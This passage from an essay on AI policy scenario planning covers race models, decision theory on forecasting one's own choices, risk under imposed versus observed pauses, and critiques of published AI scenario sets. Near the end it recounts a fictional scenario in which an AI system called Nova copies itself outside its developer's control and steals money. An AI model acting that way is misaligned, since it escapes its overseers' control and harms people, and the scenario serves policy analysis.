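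An outside planner could treat the race as nearly pre-determined in the prisoner's dilemma, much as Shell treated the oil exporters, but not in the stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the payoff for racing alone falls below 3, the payoff for mutual restraint. Flamos recommends looking for such thresholds by listing each actor's goals, options and criteria for choosing, then finding the outside conditions under which the actor would switch options. Scenarios on either side of the threshold describe why an actor might behave differently, so the planner doesn't have to assume its decision.

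A government with authority over both labs has more control than either lab. If, in the original game, it can detect racing and fine any lab that races, with a penalty worth 1.5, a lone racer gets 2.5 and two racing labs get 0.5 each. Holding is then better for each lab whatever the other does. For this government, whether its own labs race is close to a decision variable. No government has the same authority over both the United States and China. The two could sign a treaty, but each would still decide whether to join and comply.

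Real labs can also watch each other and react. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. People playing an idealised game may behave differently from a company's board, but the result suggests that a lab's scenarios should describe how a rival would respond to each of the lab's options. A scenario that fixes the rival's moves in advance would leave out any effect the lab's own restraint has on the rival.

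### What the race models take as given

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a well-known mathematical model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the team will avoid a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

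A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let d be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning that way would be worth about s − d to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

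(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, which means s ≤ d / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = d / e, or full safety if d is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise safety to 0.5. The danger comes from a close race between teams that badly want to stop each other from winning.

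For a team, safety is the decision variable, while its rival's capability and enmity are external. A government, however, could try to reduce enmity through diplomacy, or change the number of teams by allowing or blocking mergers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a 2020 paper, models developers who may be found out and earn nothing if they skip precautions. The chance of exposure is likewise external to a developer, but a regulator could raise it by inspecting more often.

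Race models differ on whether openness helps. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. By contrast, in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. One likely reason for the difference is that teams in the older model choose their safety once, while firms that are pacing each other need to see whether the other is also holding back. A lab can decide how much to disclose, but it would be unsure of the effect. In RAND's scheme, this is uncertainty about R, the relationships.

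Fudenberg and Koh also found that a low risk of disaster can sustain perpetual racing, while a high risk rules it out. But actors may judge the same risk differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. The two ends of a pause-or-race axis are therefore unequal, because one capable lab might be able to end a general pause by itself but could not create one.

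All of these models assume that the participants are competing for the same prize. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned that assumption for the United States and China. He argued there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence, and that talk of such a race was dangerous. China's intentions may have changed since. But if he was right at the time, an American planner who assumed in every scenario that China was racing was treating an external uncertainty as a known fact. These models take the payoffs as given, so planners still need evidence about what the other side wants.

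### Scenarios with no named user

Much of the theory behind scenarios assumes a single decision-maker. Roelich and Giesekam (2019), in *Decision making under uncertainty in climate change mitigation*, criticize most tools for long-term decisions for this assumption; the tools also assume clear objectives. Legislators, companies, researchers and worried citizens may read published AI scenarios, and they would belong in different columns of the table above.

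Some exercises have no particular user. Foresight4Food distinguishes problem-focused exercises, which centre on the factors that shape future developments, from actor-centric ones, which examine how specific actors relate to their environment. A problem-focused exercise can explain a subject well without sorting its factors into external uncertainties and decision variables.

Long time horizons make it harder to name the actors. Hughes discusses Kahn's later books about the next few decades or centuries, along with *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modelled the world's population, economy and resources. Kahn trusted human ingenuity to overcome natural limits, whereas the MIT team thought those limits were real and technology could extend them only so far. Neither could trace the future through the decisions of identifiable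 people and organisations, so both relied heavily on their general views of the world. Hughes considers such scenarios the least conclusive for decision-makers. A minister who reads that "society" adapts in one future and fails to adapt in another learns little about what the ministry should do.

Treating humanity as the user doesn't solve the problem. A pause would then count as a decision variable, because humanity as a whole could stop training AI systems, but humanity has no forum in which to make that decision. A small state that read the scenarios this way might debate whether the world should pause when it needed to prepare for the possibility that the world would not. Authors who want to reach several kinds of reader would do better to name them and classify the variables separately for each.

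### When publication changes the decision

World trade will grow or stagnate regardless of what the port's planners write about it, but AI companies and governments can read scenarios about themselves. In the stag hunt, reading one could be enough to change what they do.

Suppose each lab sees a 75 percent chance that the other will hold. Holding is then worth 2.5 on average and racing 2.375, so both hold. A widely read set of scenarios now portrays a race as likely, and each lab lowers its estimate to 60 percent. Holding is now worth 2.2 and racing 2.3, so both race. The scenarios seem to have been right, but they helped cause the race, and none of the payoffs changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scenarios would have made no difference, because racing is better whatever each lab expects the other to do.

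Some planners have tried to influence events in this way. Pierre Massé, who brought scenario methods into French national planning, wrote in 1966 of making "desirable ends a powerful enough lever to act on the present", in Hughes's translation. The government needed the consent of many other groups, and a shared picture of a good future might persuade them to work towards it. In the stag hunt, the equivalent would be raising each lab's confidence in the other above two-thirds. A warning, by contrast, is meant to make readers prevent what it describes. If the disaster never happens, that alone does not show whether the warning was mistaken or effective.

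Scenario authors should not count on having much influence. Hughes notes in *Towards improving the relevance of scenarios for public policy questions* that an earlier review found limited evidence of scenarios affecting public policy. One suggested reason is that scenarios often look much further ahead than policymakers do. AI scenarios might have more effect, because a few companies and officials make many of the important decisions and some scenarios cover only a few years, but this is a guess.

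Even so, publication is a decision variable for whoever controls the scenarios. A lab can keep its scenarios private so that its rivals don't react to them. A campaign group usually wants publicity, and should compare publishing with not publishing under the same outside conditions. If it publishes a frightening story about a race, voters might demand a pause, but the labs might also conclude that their rivals will never hold back.

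## Whether users can forecast their own choices

Planners sometimes attach a probability to each scenario. Suppose a team builds four scenarios by combining fast or slow technical progress with a pause or no pause, and gives each a probability of 25 percent. Together, these imply a 50 percent chance of a pause. That figure is odd for the government deciding whether to order the pause, because ministers can't make the decision by looking up how likely they are to choose it.

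*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophy paper, illustrates the oddity of predicting your own choices with a thought experiment. Neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and they tell you that they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go for a walk. Your prediction is well founded, but you haven't decided anything. A decision would also give you a view of your future, but that view would rest on your reasons for walking rather than on evidence that you will.

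### The case against probabilities for one's own acts

Wolfgang Spohn (1977) argued in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* that a decision model must not contain subjective probabilities (degrees of belief) for the decision-maker's own acts. He allowed only trivial exceptions, such as the probability of an act given that very act, which is 1. By an act he meant something the decision-maker fully controls within the model. A model can treat walking across town as an act if it ignores everything that might get in the way.

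His simplest reason is that these probabilities aren't needed to make the decision. If the oil company deciding whether to build a refinery thinks oil is equally likely to be $40 or $100, building brings an average profit of $852 million a year, and not building brings $800 million. The calculation uses only the profits and the probabilities of the two oil prices, so the result is the same whether the directors think they are 90 percent or 10 percent likely to build.

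Spohn also argued from betting. Somebody who thinks rain 60 percent likely should pay up to 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, so the highest price they would pay, divided by the prize, measures their belief. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Wlodek Rabinowicz, 2002) uses an example to show that this measure fails when people bet on their own acts. To adapt the example to the port, suppose that deepening the channel would leave the board £4 million worse off. Somebody offers the board a ticket that costs £10 million and pays £15 million if it digs. The £5 million gain exceeds the loss, so the board buys the ticket and digs. It would refuse a ticket that costs £4 million and pays £6 million, because the £2 million gain is too small, even though the price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases. The board's answers therefore depend on what digging is worth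 to it and don't show how likely it thought it was to dig.

People say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn took this to be a prediction about the weather, fashion and other circumstances that might make shorts a good idea. He thought the remark was out of place once the speaker had to decide what to wear.

The ban also covers anything that depends on the act. Suppose a government puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent if it pauses development and 20 percent if it does not. If it adds that the overall risk is 14 percent, it has implied a 60 percent chance that it will pause, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. In general, with the upright bar meaning "given":

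P(pause) = [P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe | no pause)] / [P(catastrophe | pause) − P(catastrophe | no pause)]

On Spohn's view, a government that can order a pause may state the risk under each option, but it should not state a single overall risk while it is still deciding.

Isaac Levi, another philosopher, gave the position its slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction. His own argument, restated by Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, runs roughly as follows for a person who prefers act A to act B:

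1. The rules of rational choice must sometimes rule out an act that the person could have chosen.
2. While deliberating, the person must regard every option as a serious possibility, which means that nothing they are already certain of excludes it.
3. If the person has probabilities for A and B, these equal the rates at which they would bet on A and B.
4. The person would pay any price up to the full prize for a bet on A, since they can take the bet, do A and collect. Their betting rate for A is therefore 1.
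5. So they are certain to do A. B is no longer a serious possibility, and by the second premise it is no longer an option.
6. Only A is left, so the rules of choice have nothing to rule out. The same would happen in every decision, which contradicts the first premise.

Levi concludes that a person should not assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. He doesn't say that doing so is incoherent, but he considers the numbers "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that does nothing. He also accepts that the argument holds only if probabilities and betting rates are the same thing.

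### Replies to Spohn and Levi

Most critics attack that last assumption. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek (2016) says he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If somebody promised him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake, and his confidence would drop. The bet changes how likely he is to fall asleep, so it cannot measure what he believed before. Rabinowicz likewise says that where the offer of a bet would alter a belief, we should stop measuring the belief by bets, but need not deny that it exists.

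Rabinowicz also questions the step in which the person pays the full prize for a bet on A. A driver stuck behind a lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, yet unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerve. Likewise, someone might be willing to do A and bet on it together, but wary of the bet alone. Levi answers that a person who controls both the act and the bet has no room for such doubt. That seems right for someone who makes both choices at once, but it moves the argument further from ordinary uncertainty about what one will do.

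Hájek also objects that rational people need not be sure they will act rationally, since their evidence about themselves is rarely that good. Even a person who is sure of choosing the best option may still have to work out which one it is. Until they do, they can reasonably be unsure what they will choose, and probability is the usual way to express that uncertainty.

He adds that the thesis looks especially implausible for groups, which matters here because most scenario users are organisations. While ministers argue about a pause, their analysts can put the chance of one at 70 percent, and the department that would run the inspections can start hiring. Rabinowicz describes a similar division within one mind, where the part that forms beliefs could hold a prediction that the part that chooses must do without. He considers this the most attractive reading of Spohn and Levi's thesis, though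 he rejects the thesis.

Rabinowicz thinks predictions could even help people choose, by letting them spend less time on options they are unlikely to take. Scenario users should be careful with this advice. If officials never study a pause because they think it unlikely, it will probably stay unlikely for that reason.

James M. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, goes further and holds that people need beliefs about their own decisions to act deliberately at all. He considers these beliefs self-fulfilling. As a person comes to prefer A, they grow more confident that they will decide on A, and this growing confidence is itself evidence that they will. But he does not think these beliefs help justify the act. In a passage that Liu and Price (2019) quote in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, he says it is always fallacious to argue from "I am likely to do this"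 to "I should do this".

Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Levi's side uses "intention" for what Joyce considers a special kind of belief. Joyce also accepts that people who are deliberating may set aside evidence about what they are likely to do, which Liu and Price consider the core of Levi's thesis. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), her reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova likewise thinks he overlooked the most plausible version of the view.

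This much agreement is enough for scenario work. A probability on the user's own axis may be useful to the user's staff, allies and rivals, but it should not count for or against any option when the user compares options. If a team gives "pause" a weight of 20 percent and then averages over all its scenarios, the pause affects the result less because the government seemed unlikely to choose it.

### Choices the user will make later

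Spohn and Levi's thesis is easiest to accept for a decision a person is making now. Levi allows that people can predict their own later choices, just as they can predict other people's. A pause in AI development depends on many later choices, because someone has to keep it going.

Moral philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, best known from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. In its version, a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and does the work, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor refuses, the student will ask somebody else and get a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but never does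 the work, the student will get no job. The professor is able to do the work but would not.

Actualists hold that what people ought to do depends partly on what they would do next, so the professor should refuse. Possibilists hold that it depends on what they could do next, so the professor should agree, because agreeing is the first step in the best course available. Possibilists object that actualism lets people use their own faults as an excuse. Actualists can reply that if the professor agreed, the student would end up with no job.

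In a passage quoted by *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), the actualists Jackson and Pargetter accept the awkward result that the professor ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write the comments. Nobody can do both, but if the professor did say yes and write, saying yes would no longer lead to nothing, and the reason for refusing would disappear. Jackson and Pargetter also separated the question of how to evaluate options from that of which options to compare. According to the extract in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), which options to compare depends on exactly what one wants to know.

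Suppose a government can order a five-year pause or pass a law that requires safety tests without a pause. It estimates the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent if the pause lasts, 8 percent under the testing law, and 12 percent if a successor ends the pause after two years, because companies would then rush to make up lost time. The outcomes rank in the same order as the professor's, but here the successor would be the one who fails to follow through. The present government should therefore treat the successor's decision as an external uncertainty. Even a possibilist can agree, since possibilism concerns the best series of acts that one agent can perform, and this government can't perform its successor's acts.

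The philosophers usually assume, to keep things simple, that there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism*, which defends a third answer to the dispute, starts instead from the idea that the future is open. A government will usually have only a probability to work with. If r is the chance that the successor keeps the pause, the risk from ordering one, in percent, is:

5r + 12(1 − r) = 12 − 7r

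Ordering a pause carries a risk below 8 percent when r, the chance that the pause survives, is more than four-sevenths, or about 57 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, the risk is 9.9 percent, and the testing law is better.

The present government can also affect r. Suppose it can either order the pause by decree, which a successor can quickly cancel, or write it into a treaty. If the treaty raises r from 30 to 70 percent, the risk falls to 7.1 percent and the pause becomes the better choice. Planners would miss this if they wrote "the successor breaks the pause" into every scenario, so they should estimate how the successor would respond to each way of setting up the pause.

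The government is closer to the professor's position if it expects to give in itself, perhaps when companies threaten to move abroad. If ministers can settle the matter today by passing a law that binds them, they should treat that law as an option. If they can't, they should treat their later conduct as something to predict. On the day the companies call, the ministers' conduct becomes a decision variable again, so scenarios for that day's meeting should not assume that the government gives in.

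### Overall, observed and imposed risk

Even a good forecast of a government's choice can mislead people about its effects. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a warning event, such as an AI system causing a serious accident that people manage to contain. The chance that the government pauses AI development is 80 percent if the event happens and 10 percent if it does not. After the event, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with a pause and 40 percent without one. Without the event, the risk is 5 percent with a pause and 10 percent without one.

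Of 1,000 possible futures, the event happens in 200, and the government pauses in 160 of those. It also pauses in 80 of the 800 futures without the event.

| | Futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning event, pause** | 160 | 20% | 32 |
| **Warning event, no pause** | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| **No event, pause** | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| **No event, no pause** | 720 | 10% | 72 |
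| **All futures** | 1,000 | 12.4% | 124 |

The overall risk is 124 in 1,000, or 12.4 percent.

The risk of catastrophe given an observed pause is 15 percent, because 32 + 4 = 36 of the 240 futures with a pause contain a catastrophe. Of the 760 futures without a pause, 16 + 72 = 88 contain one, or about 11.6 percent. Catastrophe is therefore more common where the government has paused.

To find the risk under an imposed pause, we have to make the government pause in all 1,000 futures without changing the chance of the warning event. The 200 futures with the event then have a 20 percent risk, and the other 800 have a 5 percent risk. Each group produces 40 catastrophes, for a total of 80, or 8 percent. If the government never pauses, the risks are 40 percent and 10 percent. Each group then produces 80 catastrophes, for a total of 160, or 16 percent, so imposing a pause halves the risk.

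The comparison reverses because the observed pauses mostly happen in dangerous futures. Two-thirds of the futures with a pause also have the warning event (160 out of 240), compared with about 5 percent of the futures without a pause (40 out of 760). The event makes both a pause and a catastrophe more likely. Similarly, serious illness makes people more likely both to be in hospital and to die, so hospital patients die more often than people at home, even though sending them home would not save them.

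The right figure depends on who is asking. A foreign investor who hears only that the government has paused should raise their estimate of the risk from 12.4 to 15 percent, because the pause suggests that something has gone wrong. A government that must commit before it knows whether there will be a warning should compare 8 percent with 16 percent. If it can wait to find out, it should compare 20 percent with 40 percent after a warning, or 5 percent with 10 percent if there has been none.

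The 12.4 percent figure is of little use to the government because it depends on the government's own habits. The overall risk would be 12 percent if the government paused only after a warning event and 8 percent if it always paused. The 8 percent figure also assumes that a pause works as well without a warning event as after one. Companies that have seen no accident might be slower to obey, and planners would then need a figure higher than 5 percent for pauses without a warning event.

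Decision-makers can sometimes learn from their own leanings. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) shows this with an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. You are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10 to you, a miss −10 and holding fire 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss and also makes them more likely to shoot. Seventy percent of those with the lesion shoot, against 10 percent of those without it. At first, shooting seems worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75 percent of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if you are sure that you are about to shoot, the value drops to 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5.

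Joyce argues that you should not act on the first figure until you have taken account of what your own inclination reveals. Here a probability for your own act is useful because it is evidence about what the act would cause. Ministers might be in a similar position if their security officials suddenly began to favour a pause and would not say why. In the warning-event example, this evidence would not change the decision, since a pause halves the risk with or without the event. It could change the decision if a pause were harmful in one of the two cases.

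### Conditional forecasts about AI policy

A conditional forecast estimates one thing assuming another happens, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 if the United States pauses development by 2030. In the invented world, accurate forecasters would put that chance at 15 percent with a pause and 11.6 percent without one. Imposing a pause lowers the risk by eight percentage points, but a reader could easily conclude from these forecasts that it raises the risk by more than three. Better forecasters would not help, because these are the correct answers to the question as worded. A prediction market that cancels all bets if no pause happens has the same problem, since its traders win or lose only in the futures where the government chose to pause.

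Liu and Price quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 2000 that "actions change the probabilities that acts normally obey". Past pauses, for example, show what tends to accompany a pause when people order one for their usual reasons. A government considering one for a different reason, or at a different time, can't assume the same pattern will hold.

Real pauses have followed warnings, as both of OpenAI's did in 2026. A forecaster who compared months with and without a pause would find serious incidents clustered around the pauses. Blaming the pauses for the incidents would be a mistake, and two cases are far too few to measure a pause's effect.

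The bias can also run the other way. Voters might elect a cautious government that pauses development, pays for more safety research and inspects laboratories more often. Catastrophe would then be rarer after pauses partly because of the research and inspections, so a conditional forecast would overstate how much the pause itself reduces the risk.

Sarma and colleagues were asking about imposed changes when they had forecasters estimate how AI timelines would shift under different policies, and the wording of a question needs to make that clear. One way is to state what the government knows when it acts: "Suppose there has been no serious accident by 2030. What is the risk if the government pauses anyway, and what is it if it does not?" A matching pair of questions would cover the case where there has been an accident. From the answers and the chance of an accident, a reader can work out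 all the figures for imposed risk in the example. The method deals only with causes that the question-writer has thought of. If a government acts on secret intelligence, outside forecasters will still partly be inferring the danger from its decision to pause.

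## How AI scenario axes can hide who decides

Many scenarios about advanced AI are written for governments, which also make some of the decisions the scenarios describe. An axis running from weak to strong international cooperation, for example, doesn't mention the particular governments whose actions make cooperation weak or strong. The criticism of such axes is that they present decisions as circumstances, so officials plan how to cope with weak cooperation instead of asking who could strengthen it. Five scenario sets published between 2022 and 2026 show how far this criticism holds.

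### Priorities, concentration and power

In 2024 the Global Strategy Group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, used four AI scenarios based on a two-by-two matrix. One axis is safety and responsibility, and the other is inclusion and access. In the ideal scenario, the "global governance system" secures both. It prioritises one over the other in two scenarios and achieves neither in the worst.

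The natural users of the matrix are the OECD's member governments. They are part of that system, as are other states, international bodies and arguably the AI companies. Together, the members could do a lot to shift outcomes on both axes through laws, research funding and treaties, but a single member could do much less. A minister can learn from the matrix which future is best, but not which government or company would have to act differently to bring it about.

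The matrix also mixes a choice with its result. Governments can choose to put safety first, but they may still fail to achieve it if the technical problems are too hard. None of the four scenarios describes a world where people try hard to make AI safe and fail, although an official responsible for AI safety might need to plan for that.

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers policymakers five scenarios with two endings each. The axes are whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors lead development. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present the same scenarios in *Advanced AI* and concede that the axes are not precisely defined.

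The two axes simplify a longer list of nine yes-or-no questions. Some are technical, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Others are about decisions, such as whether the US and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on the most powerful models. The Centre for Future Generations treated every answer as a state of the world that either comes about or does not, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

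The team chose the nine factors from 25 candidates by asking whether each would change important decisions and whether it was reasonably independent of the others. Neither criterion concerns who controls the factor, so a decision could pass as easily as the approach channel did in the port's ranking exercise.

The team then discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without very rapid gains. But governments decide whether to launch national projects, and two governments could each launch one out of fear of the other, even if the technology later fell short of their expectations. By ruling this out, the team treated a political choice as if it depended on a technical condition.

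RAND's best-known set also uses concentration as an axis. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, wrote eight scenarios to help policymakers prepare the United States and its allies for AGI. They revised the scenarios after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and chose them for the size of their effects, not their likelihood. The scenarios combine two degrees of centralization with four results:

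| Result | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States gains power** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| **US adversaries gain power** | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| **Both lose power** | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| **AGI development halts** | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues call centralization a crucial determinant of the result. The US government has some influence over it and could, for example, merge the leading labs into one national programme or give smaller developers access to computing. Labs can spread the technology by publishing their models' weights. But how many developers can compete also depends on the cost of training, which nobody simply chooses. As with the European Commission and AI mergers, a planner needs to know why a scenario has only one developer before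 using it to test a policy that could change that number.

The results are outcomes, so they have the same problem as the earlier axis from "AI is safe" to "AI is dangerous". A US official can't use "The New '90s" to find out whether a policy would strengthen the United States, because the scenario already assumes that AGI does so. The last row has a different problem, because it lists a halt, which governments or companies might choose, as a geopolitical result.

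### Decisions rated like technical facts

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) offers a template for AI scenarios with 14 dimensions. Each has three or four possible conditions, which gives about 15 million combinations. The dimensions include race dynamics, international governance and corporate governance alongside technical questions, such as whether current machine-learning methods can lead to general intelligence and how long it will take. The template is meant to help "leaders" plan, but the paper does not specify which leaders.

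A survey asked people with some knowledge of AI safety or governance to rate the likelihood and impact of every condition, and received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact. On a scale from 0 to 100, an AI arms race scored 67 for likelihood, strong international governance 43, and a sudden leap to superintelligence 45. An intelligence analyst with no say over any of these could reasonably treat all three scores as estimates of external conditions. But a government negotiating an AI treaty should not treat the governance score that way, because it partly reflects what respondents expected that government to do. Some respondents worked at leading AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI, so they may have been predicting their own employers' behaviour.

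Strong international governance scored only 15 for impact, while weak governance scored 73. Respondents seem to have taken impact to mean disruption or harm, so the low score doesn't mean that governance makes little difference. A policymaker would learn more from the 58-point gap than from either score alone, but the gap is not an estimate of what a treaty would achieve.

The analysis then grouped conditions by how closely their scores were related. One group contained weak governance, an arms race, falling safety standards, a sudden leap and a timeline under 20 years. The other contained cooperation, strong governance and a timeline over 40 years. This grouping bundles political choices with the speed of the technology. A government that wanted to know how much strong governance would help if AI advanced suddenly would need a scenario with both conditions, but they are in different groups.

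Kilian and colleagues partly separated out what policy can change by putting five dimensions in a "control" group, which they described as the main areas where policy can have a direct effect. The group includes international and corporate governance but not race dynamics. Yet their definition of an arms race includes two government policies, taking control of research and using top companies as an arm of military power.

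### Leaving out the user's own policy

The UK Government Office for Science handled this more deliberately in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which is for policymakers across the UK government. It has five scenarios and six axes: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. One of its stated principles is to leave out "any policy intervention from the UK government" so that departments can use the scenarios to test and develop policies. Climate modellers do something similar when they project emissions without new climate policy.

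In GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, the adoption axis covered both how widely people used AI and what happened to jobs. The new set has a separate axis for each, because widespread AI could either replace workers or help them do more. This makes it easier to test an employment policy in a world where AI is widely used but few people have lost their jobs.

However, it is hard to exclude British policy completely. In "Augmented Growth", AI transforms public services, and allies agree on international safety standards. The UK government runs or funds many of those services and is presumably one of the allies. Legal limits help keep humans involved in most tasks, and Parliament can change many of those limits. A health minister testing a plan to bring AI into hospitals would first have to remove some of the scenario's achievements, or the test would assume the plan had already worked.

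The exclusion covers only UK policy. The scenarios still include American and Chinese decisions, which is sensible because British ministers have to prepare for them. In "Take-Off", the United States controls access to the most capable systems and China is close behind, which leads to an arms race. For a British official this is largely external, though the UK might influence it through diplomacy or its work on AI safety.

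The five sets compare as follows. The entries on who could move the axes are judgements.

| Set | Intended user | Axes | Who could move them | What the authors say about policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Member governments | Safety and responsibility, inclusion and access | Governments acting together, and AI companies | The priorities of the global governance system shape the future |
| Centre for Future Generations | Policymakers | Speed of progress, concentration of development | Governments and labs influence both, but nobody controls the speed | Decisions made today will shape outcomes for decades |
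| Pavel and colleagues | US policymakers | Centralization, geopolitical result | The US and Chinese governments and the labs influence both | Policy can significantly affect how AGI develops |
| GO-Science | UK policymakers | Six, from capability to global cooperation | The UK has most influence over adoption and jobs at home, and other states and the labs over the rest | The scenarios leave out new UK policy so that users can test it |
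| Kilian and colleagues | Leaders in general | Fourteen, including governance, race dynamics and timeline | Governments and companies decide some, and nobody decides others | Policy can directly change five dimensions, not including race dynamics |

### The argument against these axes

The charge that such axes hide who decides has three steps:

1. Authors describe something that people decide as a condition of the world, for example "coordination is weak".
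2. Readers treat conditions as things to adapt to.
3. Readers therefore ask how to cope with weak coordination, and not who should coordinate.

This does harm only if a reader could influence the coordination, as the US government could but a small state with no AI industry could not.

The wording often leaves out the people who decide. In the UK summary of "Take-Off", safety "is deprioritised amid race dynamics". For this to happen, companies would have to cut their safety work and governments would have to let them. RAND's headings for the two halts likewise do not identify who stops AGI development. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter item, describes "The Corked Bottle" as a future in which "the world" halts development after a malfunction. An American official couldn't tell from this whether the scenario depends on Congress, a treaty or the companies.

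The Centre for Future Generations' definitions are clearer about who decides. They name the governments that would launch the rival projects and specify that the United States, the EU and China would all have to join the safety agreement. The summary omits these details when it reduces the nine questions to two axes. A busy minister may read only the summary, which describes development simply as "centralised" or "decentralised".

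### When nobody chooses to slow down

AI progress might slow because developers hit technical limits or because somebody decides to slow it. In the two UK scenarios with slower progress, the causes are technical limits, shortages of computing and data, and a conflict that disrupts supply chains, not anyone's decision to slow down. The rule against including UK policy doesn't explain this, since an American or Chinese pause would not be UK policy. GO-Science may have thought a pause unlikely by 2030. Its scenarios came out in June 2026, two months before the first of OpenAI's pauses, although those pauses were much too short to count as a slowdown on this scale.

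Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* followed a 2025 workshop held by a Canadian think tank and Canada's Privy Council Office. The report allows for a deliberate slowdown but combines it with a natural one in its "plateau" trajectory, in which AI advances significantly and then slows in some areas, possibly because of natural bottlenecks or policy decisions.

A government would need to plan differently for a plateau caused by a natural bottleneck than for one caused by a treaty. With a natural bottleneck, the government needs no inspectors to maintain the slowdown, because nobody can get past it by cheating. With a treaty, a secret project could break the plateau, and progress might jump when the treaty ends. AI could be equally capable in 2030 in both cases, so an axis that measures only capability would not distinguish them.

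### Coping and acting

The instructions that accompany the scenarios give some support to the claim that readers treat conditions as things to adapt to. GO-Science suggests that departments ask "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" In its earlier edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, uncertainties combine to form a future "in which policy makers will operate", and the 2026 edition refers to conditions in which they "must operate". The Centre for Future Generations introduces its five main lessons as places where societies will need more resilience.

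But all of these authors also want readers to act. GO-Science says that better futures are possible "with the right intervention". Özcan and colleagues offer to identify decision points for policymakers, and Pavel and colleagues hope readers will think about how policy affects AGI. People can also try to influence conditions, as the port's board did with the railway. So we can't assume that readers always treat conditions as things to adapt to.

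The Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario is a good test because it contains many decisions by identifiable actors. An AI system called Nova copies itself outside its developer's control and steals money, and the US president asks American companies to pause deployment. Later a fictional lab, EthosAI, decides it can't safely release its newest model and urges Washington and Beijing to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. The American and Chinese presidents refuse to stop internal development, but they agree to restrict public releases and to ban open-source models above a certain size. Readers can easily see who decides, and that the presidents could have decided otherwise.

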